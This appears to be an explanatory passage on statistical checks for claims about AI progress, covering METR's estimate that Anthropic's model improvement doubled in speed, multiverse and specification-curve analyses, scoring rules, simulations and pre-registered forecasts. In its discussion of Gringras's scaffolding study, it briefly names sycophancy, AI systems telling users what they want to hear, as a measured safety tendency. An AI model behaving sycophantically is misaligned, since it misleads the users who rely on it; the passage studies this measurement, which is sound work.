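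This matters for any forecast in which computation stops growing while algorithms continue to improve at the historical rate. If most of the measured improvement came from larger computing budgets, it would slow as growth in those budgets slowed. The evidence against a single multiplier is good, but the factor of 352 is much less certain. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the researchers extrapolated from there to budgets of about 10^22 operations. They also acknowledge that better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

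*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the standard formula is wrong but offers another reason for the pattern. Developers may have produced algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected budgets to grow. If budgets had stayed flat, developers might have looked for methods that help small language models and found more than the historical record suggests.

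### Whether Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed

The choice of baseline also affects one of the most widely reported findings of late 2026. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff to estimate that the company was improving its language models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, shortened this to twice as fast as "a year ago", which replaces a 19-month baseline with a single date.

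Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the interval understates the uncertainty at the lower end. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

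Epoch's public scores allow a rough check on the baseline. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's best public score rose at a rate of 22.4 points a year. The table compares that rate with the rates over different parts of METR's baseline period, again using only the first and last scores.

| Baseline | Points a year | Later pace divided by baseline |
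|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to February 2025 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| February 2025 to September 2025 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| February 2024 to September 2025 | 12.9 | 1.7 |

METR's long baseline looks reasonable, since it averages a fast year and a slow seven months. Comparing with only the months just before the change would have produced a more dramatic result. The ratio in the last row also depends on when the later period ends. It would be 1.3 if the period stopped twelve days earlier, with Claude Opus 4.8. These ratios are for public language models on a different index, so they can't confirm or refute METR's 1.9, but they show how much a few releases can change such a figure.

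The effect of that one release suggests that part of the speed-up may have been a jump. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year, with one extra jump of 6 points halfway through the last year. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year would rise by 24 points, 1.6 times the true pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different subsets of language models and found that a jump at the release of Anthropic's Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also matched the data well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but this version still includes a real, though smaller, acceleration.

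In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist questions what the baseline represents. On Epoch's index, the pace of OpenAI's releases roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did not change until late 2025, when it also doubled. On this view, METR compared Anthropic before and after a change in training that OpenAI had made a year earlier, so help from AI systems need not be the cause of Anthropic's faster pace.

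Epoch's scores support this only in part. Anthropic's rate of 12.9 points a year during the baseline period was already close to the overall record's 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived, so Anthropic had less catching up to do than the argument implies. But the argument could help explain why the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' language models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its language models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. A third possibility is that the other developers had already sped up during the baseline period, which would leave a smaller change to find.

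The baseline mainly affects the estimated size of the acceleration, which is a separate question from its cause. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although it thinks other factors contributed more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the speed-up. The cause matters for Anthropic's own safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's language models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July.

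Outsiders can redraw the published graph, but they can't repeat the whole analysis with another baseline. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain about how to combine them.

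## Checks that separate a finding from an artifact of the fit

Researchers found most of the errors in scaling laws and time horizons by changing one part of an analysis and rerunning it, or by testing a method on simulated data with a known answer. Statisticians have turned both checks into standard procedures. No procedure detects every kind of artifact, so passing one is evidence only against the errors it could have revealed.

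### Running every defensible specification

A multiverse analysis repeats one analysis under every reasonable combination of choices. Steegen et al. (2016) demonstrated it on two psychology studies, which had reported that fertility affects religiosity in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. They listed five choices in preparing the data, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile and whether a woman dating one partner counts as single. The reasonable combinations gave 120 versions of the first study's data and 210 of the second's.

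The published effect in the first study was statistically significant, but only 7 of the 120 versions (6%) were. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would give about that many on average if there were no effect. In the second study, 88 of the 210 versions (42%) were significant, and the result depended mainly on who counted as single and which days counted as fertile. Where no option is clearly better, Steegen et al. recommend reserving judgement and improving the measurements. A clearer question about relationships would have cut the 120 versions to 40. Similarly, for time horizons, timing more people on long tasks would mean analysts didn't have to decide how far to trust researchers' estimates.

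Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) proposed a similar method in *Specification Curve*. According to FORRT's glossary entry *Specification Curve Analysis*, the two methods display results differently, and specification curve analysis adds a statistical test. The analyst plots the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one below it. If the marks for one option cluster at one end, that choice strongly affects the result.

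Simonsohn and his co-authors applied this method to a disputed finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Across 1,728 specifications, the estimated effect ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates were positive, but only 37 specifications gave a statistically significant result in support of the finding. Critics had published four replies with analyses in which the effect disappeared, and they could have used any of nearly 1,700 specifications to make the same point.

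Researchers have begun to use these methods on AI evaluations. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six language models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside scaffolds, the software that lets a model work in steps or divides its task among several copies. The plan listed 29 analytic choices and defined one curve with 18 specifications and another with 384. Scoring refusals by keywords instead of using a language model as judge would have made four of the five exploratory findings new, reversed or overstated.

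AI systems can also do the reanalysis. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) plots specification curves for ten papers, showing each estimate as a ratio to the published one, and marks the three choices that most often overturned each result. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) includes a curve for METR's trial of how AI assistance affects how long programming takes. In another of its tests, AI analysts received one human team's documented method for a study of football referees. Their estimates clustered around the team's, and the analysts differed on choices that the team's report had not mentioned.

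### How much changes when nothing changes

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) tested every combination of three choices in Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges which of two answers is better. GPT-4.1 judged answers by GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 prompts. The choices were whether the judge received the usual criteria or criteria that put accuracy first, whether it gave its reasoning along with its verdict, and whether it read a description of the task. A score above 50 favours GPT-4.1 mini.

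GPT-4.1 mini scored between 53.0 and 53.9 in the four setups with reasoning. Its lead disappeared in the four without reasoning, where it scored between 49.4 and 49.9. Removing the reasoning lowered the score by 3.7 points on average, while each of the other choices moved it by about 0.3. Without reasoning, the judge rarely reversed its verdicts, but under the usual criteria it called ties on 43.5% of prompts instead of 18.5%. The setups without reasoning also dropped some other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not account for the whole change.

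Yorke also ran every setup again without changing anything. With the default setup, the average score moved by about a point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. The changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. An analyst who ran each setup once would have blamed much of this variation on the instructions. Yorke therefore calculates

excess = changes between two setups − average of the changes when each setup runs again.

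The accuracy-first criteria changed 26.9% of outcomes. Rerunning the two setups without changes altered 21.2% and 19.3% of outcomes, so the criteria's effect exceeded the average rerun difference by only 6.7 points. When AI systems give different answers on different runs, a multiverse analysis also needs unchanged repeats, because without them nobody can tell how much of the spread comes from the choices.

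### Eight versions of one ratio

In an invented example, an analyst reports that system B's 50% horizon is twice system A's. The analyst fitted a separate slope for each system, gave tasks in large families less weight, and used all the tasks, including a few that are public. The analyst could just as reasonably have fitted one shared slope, weighted every task equally, or left out the public tasks. Two options for each of three choices give eight specifications.

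| Slopes | Task weights | Tasks | A's horizon (hours) | B's horizon (hours) | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Less for large families | All | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2.00 |
| Separate | Equal | All | 3.0 | 6.3 | 2.10 |
| Shared | Less for large families | All | 2.9 | 5.2 | 1.79 |
| Shared | Equal | All | 2.9 | 5.5 | 1.90 |
| Separate | Less for large families | Private only | 2.8 | 3.6 | 1.29 |
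| Separate | Equal | Private only | 2.8 | 3.9 | 1.39 |
| Shared | Less for large families | Private only | 2.7 | 3.2 | 1.19 |
| Shared | Equal | Private only | 2.7 | 3.4 | 1.26 |

The analyst compares rows that differ in only one choice to find which choice affects the ratio most. Leaving out the public tasks cuts the ratio by about a third in all four pairs. Sharing the slope cuts it by 8% to 10%, and equal weights raise it by 5% to 8%. B is ahead in every row, but the factor of two depends on including the public tasks.

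Changing one choice at a time from the published analysis would have taken four fits. The full grid also shows whether the choices interact. For example, a shared slope might have mattered only when the long public tasks were included, and four fits could have missed that.

The next step is to examine the public tasks. If B's developer trained on them, the ratio from the private tasks is the better estimate. If B is simply good at that kind of work, leaving out the public tasks discards real evidence. Testing both systems on new, unpublished tasks of the same kind might settle which explanation is right, but fitting more curves won't.

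Each ratio also needs its own uncertainty interval. The analyst can't get one from two intervals like those METR publishes, because METR's bootstrap draws new tasks separately for each AI system. When both systems share a draw, a large number of easy tasks raises both horizons but changes their ratio much less. The analyst should therefore draw one set of task families, refit both systems on it, record the ratio, and repeat.

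### Why the spread is not a probability

In four of the eight rows, B's horizon is at least 1.79 times A's. This doesn't mean there is a 50% chance that the true ratio is that high, because the share depends on which fits the analyst includes. Suppose the analyst adds two more curves and fits each with both weightings, but only to the full set of tasks. If all four new ratios are near two, the share rises from four in eight to eight in twelve, although the analyst has learned nothing new about the public tasks. Simonsohn and his co-authors exclude specifications that are nearly identical. This helps, but people can disagree about how different two curves must be to count separately.

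Some specifications also deserve more weight than others because researchers have better reasons for choosing them. In *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, Short et al. (2026) point out that researchers can often defend their choices but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them. In METR's data, a shared slope predicted unseen results best, so an analyst has some reason to prefer the rows that use one. Steegen et al. accept such preferences but recommend showing every plausible option so that readers can see what difference they make.

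A narrow spread can also be misleading, because every specification may share the same false assumption. All eight rows use the same human times, so if the recorded times of the longest tasks are too high, B's horizon is probably too long in every row. Similarly, Kaplan's scaling runs included no small networks trained with a suitable warmup, and fitting the same runs differently would not have added any.

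### Predicting results left out of the fit

Cross-validation needs a rule for scoring predictions, and a poor rule can reward the wrong statistical model. A proper scoring rule is one under which forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. Suppose an AI system's true chance of success on a task is 70%. Under the Brier score, the squared error of the forecast, a forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of

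0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21,

while a forecast of 100% has an expected penalty of 0.30. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, the forecast of 70% would expect 0.42 and the forecast of 100% only 0.30. That rule would favour a curve that exaggerates.

The logarithmic score, which METR's fit uses as its penalty, is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore determine the result of a comparison under the logarithmic score but not the Brier score, which is a good reason to report both.

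Nguyen and Fithian compare curves at every success level. Their elementary score for a level q penalizes a curve only when its prediction falls on the wrong side of q. The Brier score is twice the sum of these penalties over all values of q from 0 to 1, and every other proper score for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted sum of them. If one curve has the lower elementary score at every q, it also does better under every proper score. Their flexible curves had lower elementary scores than the shared-slope logistic fit at almost every level above 0.4.

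The choice of what to leave out matters as much as the scoring rule. When Barry left out a family of tasks, he removed only one AI system's results on it and kept the other systems' results. Nguyen and Fithian left out each family for all systems at once and still found that the shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 scores.

Cross-validation can miss errors that matter. In Barry's comparison, the old logistic fit with the accidental penalty predicted about as well as the corrected one, because errors on long tasks have little effect on an average over mostly short tasks.

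For the same reason, good predictions for held-out tasks don't justify extending a curve past the longest task. A harder test is to fit the curve to tasks under four hours and predict the results on longer ones. If those predictions are wrong, there is no reason to trust the curve at 100 hours. Even if they are right, they support the curve only up to the length of the longest task.

### Simulating a known answer

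An analyst can test a method directly by choosing the true answer, generating artificial data of the same size and noisiness as the real data, and running the whole analysis on them. Repeating this many times shows whether the estimates are too high or too low on average and how often the 95% intervals contain the true answer. Czech and colleagues showed that fitted parabolas can misplace the best model size even when the data contain no noise.

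An analyst should also simulate data in which the effect is absent. For the hurricane study, Simonsohn and his co-authors propose shuffling the names among the storms, which removes any link between names and deaths but leaves everything else in place. They then run all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled data set. If every specification had a 5% false-alarm rate, about 86 would be significant on average, 43 of them in the predicted direction, so the actual count of 37 is unimpressive. A formal test needs the full spread of counts across the shuffled data sets as well as the average. Because the specifications all use the same storms, most shuffles might give almost no significant results and a few might give hundreds.

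An analyst testing whether AI progress has accelerated should compare the real data with steady growth. This means generating artificial data sets in which horizons scatter around a straight line on a logarithmic axis, searching each one for a break as in the real analysis, and counting how often the search finds one. Shuffling the release dates wouldn't work here, because it would remove the whole trend and not only the acceleration.

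*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for signs that developers tune their AI systems to the benchmarks whose scores they publish. It compares the abilities estimated from those benchmarks with the abilities estimated from others, then checks the difference against a null distribution, the range of differences expected without such tuning. The difference was not significant. To find out how reliably the method would detect tuning, an analyst could add a known amount of it to artificial scores and count how often the method finds it.

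A simulation includes only the errors that the analyst thought to put in. For example, a simulation with exact human times can't show how errors in those times affect a horizon, and one in which every task has the same hazard can't show how a mix of tasks with different hazards can look like a falling hazard.

### Checks in the UK AI Security Institute's method

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method with several of these checks built in. The method comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and uses hierarchical Bayesian statistical models. Hierarchical models reflect how questions belong to benchmarks and benchmarks to subjects, so the estimate for a benchmark with few results can draw on results from similar ones. In Bayesian models, the analyst starts with a prior, a stated range of plausible values, and updates it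 with the data.

A prior can contain strong assumptions by accident, so Luettgau and colleagues recommend a prior predictive check, which simulates results from the prior before any fitting. Suppose an analyst, trying to assume very little, gives an AI system's log-odds of success a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. A simulation would show that this prior puts about 65% of the probability on success rates below 1% or above 99%. A standard deviation of 1, which Luettgau and colleagues use for overall performance, puts 95% of the probability on success rates between about 12% and 88%.

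Analysts can compare statistical models with WAIC, which estimates how accurately each model would predict new data. The estimate uses the model's fit to the existing data, with a deduction for flexibility, so the analyst doesn't have to refit the model many times. But WAIC calculated over single answers estimates accuracy on more answers of the same kind, so it can't replace testing the model on whole benchmarks or task families left out of the fit.

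Luettgau and colleagues also warn that conventional error bars are too narrow, but one of their main examples is weak evidence for this. They compare one conventional standard error with a 95% Bayesian interval, which is bound to be wider. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly. A conventional 95% interval for that score runs from 44% to 50%, almost the same as their Bayesian interval of 44% to 49%.

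The overall score differs more. Pooling all the questions gives about 78%, while the paper's method gives about 66%, midway between the subjects. The paper calls the pooled figure an overestimate, but that figure describes an average question in this collection, while the paper's figure describes an average subject.

A simulation also exposes a problem with their rule for deciding that two language models perform equally well. Under the rule, the models count as equivalent if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one model has a true success rate of 50% and answers 10,000 questions, and the other has a true rate of 60% and answers 20. With ordinary 95% intervals, they would count as equivalent about three times in four, because the second interval is so wide. Gringras avoids this by setting a margin of two percentage points in advance. Two of the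 three scaffolds lowered measured safety by 0.8 points, and Gringras calls them equivalent to direct use because the data rule out an average effect larger than the margin.

### Disturbing inputs and dropping points

An analyst who suspects an error in the data can add a larger error of the same kind and see what changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* did this with parameter counts. One test stretched the range of sizes by replacing each count N with

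m × (N/m)^s,

where m is the geometric mean of all the counts and s sets the amount of stretching. Since the loss depends on N^(−α), the fitted exponent should become α/s, and the fits gave almost exactly 0.35/s. With s at 1.1, a network ten times the average size appears 12.6 times the average, and α falls to 0.32. If β stays at 0.37, the recommended growth in model size for a budget 1,000 times larger rises from 35-fold to 42-fold. A reader can then judge whether a counting error of that size is plausible.

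An even simpler check is to remove each observation, or each group of related ones, refit the curve and report the largest change. Suppose five AI systems come out six months apart with horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 64 hours. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gives a doubling time of 4.3 months. Removing any one of the first four systems leaves it between 3.8 and 4.3 months, but removing the last raises it to six months.

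This check can fail when two unusual points skew the fit in the same way. If the fourth system's horizon were 32 hours instead of 8, the doubling time would be 3.8 months with or without the last of the five systems. It would rise to six months only if both of the last two were removed. Analysts should therefore also drop groups that could share a fault, such as all AI systems from one developer or all tasks from one source. Gringras used Claude Opus 4.6 to build much of the test software, then tested that model along with five others. The main finding about scaffolds held when the analysis was repeated without Claude.

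A point that causes a large change may still be valid. For example, the RE-Bench results that raised the horizon of Opus 4.6 seem genuine. The fit can also be wrong even when the change is small. In the Chinchilla analysis, the optimizer stopped too early and gave nearly the same answer on every resampled data set, which made the result look extremely stable.

### Different truths behind the same results

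Some claims fail before any model is fitted because they concern a quantity that is not identified. To check for this, the analyst describes one scenario in which the claim is true and another in which it is false, then works out whether they predict different results for anything the study measures. Zhao did this for the hazard within tasks.

In an item-response model, the chance of success depends on the difference between a system's ability and a task's difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. If systems A, B and C have abilities of 1, 2 and 4, they could equally have 11, 12 and 14. The data therefore can't support the claim that B is twice as able as A, though they can support the claim that the step from B to C is twice the step from A to B, provided the assumed success curve is right.

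Gringras's comparison of question formats raises the same issue. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, measured safety was 19.6 points higher with open-ended questions than with multiple-choice ones. But a program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. The gap could mean that the AI systems behaved better on open-ended questions or that the judge was more lenient. Gringras accepts that the gap measures the whole procedure. Having the judge grade the multiple-choice answers too would help separate the two explanations.

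In a complicated statistical model, an analyst can fix the disputed quantity at several values and refit everything else each time. If the model fits equally well at every value, as it may for ceilings far above the observed time horizons, the data don't show which value is right. The check also detects quantities that are identified in principle but would take far more data to estimate than anyone has.

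### Forecasts made in advance

A trend that describes the past well may still predict badly. In a backtest, the analyst fits the curve to early data only and compares its forecast with what came later. Epoch AI tested its eight growth curves this way. A backtest should cover as long a period as the real forecast does. Seven years of data allow about six separate one-year tests but only one five-year test, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2031.

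The analyst of a backtest already knows what happened, which can influence the choice of curve and starting date. Publishing a forecast before the results exist prevents this. The forecast needs to specify the curve, the data, which AI systems will count, and the scoring rule. For example, a rule can penalize a 90% interval by its width plus 20 times how far the result falls outside it. This rule is proper, and it discourages both very wide intervals and overconfident ones.

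METR's 2025 trend, a doubling every seven months, allows a rough test of this kind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out a little less than a year later. The trend predicted a horizon of about three hours by then. METR estimated 12 hours, and even Barry's lowest estimates were above five. Growth was therefore faster than the trend that year, although one result can't show whether the pace had changed permanently. METR had also published a faster trend based on 2024 and 2025 alone, so readers needed to know beforehand which of the two counted as the forecast.

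Registration prevents an analyst from choosing a specification after seeing the results, but it doesn't make the chosen one correct. Gringras registered a plan with questions meant to measure sycophancy, then realised that they tested factual recall. An addendum added a proper sycophancy benchmark and kept the old questions as a comparison. Registration made this change visible. Steegen et al. note that a registered analysis is still only one of many reasonable ones. Simonsohn et al. therefore suggest registering the whole specification curve.

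### Which errors each check would have caught

| Check | Would have caught | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Every defensible specification | GPT-3's jump in arithmetic, which disappears under edit distance; forecasts that move by years with the growth curve | Kaplan's exponent, because every fit would use the same badly trained networks |
| Held-out groups and proper scores | The flat stretch in METR's tasks between 2 and 30 minutes; the noise from fitting separate slopes | METR's accidental penalty; errors beyond the longest tasks |
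| Simulation with a known answer | The parabola's misplaced lowest point; the Chinchilla optimizer's early stop; METR's penalty | Kaplan's long warmup, unless the simulation included it |
| Disturbed inputs and dropped points | The dependence of Opus 4.6's horizon on a few tasks; the crossing point at 444 billion minutes | The Chinchilla optimizer's early stop, which made the refits agree |
| Different truths, same data | The apparent fall in hazard; claims about a distant ceiling on growth | Programming mistakes, such as METR's penalty |
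| Forecasts made in advance | Kaplan's exponent at larger budgets; the seven-month trend during 2025 | Differences between growth curves that agree until after the forecast date |

Simulation is often the best check to run first, because it needs no new data and tests the program as well as the formula. Fitting a few artificial data sets with known slopes would have shown that METR's program made curves too flat. The same test with known constants would have shown that the Chinchilla optimizer did not recover them.

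Kaplan's exponent is the hardest case in the table because reanalysing the same runs could not have fully corrected it. Hoffmann's team exposed the error by training new language models to compare the model size Kaplan's law recommended with the size they recommended.
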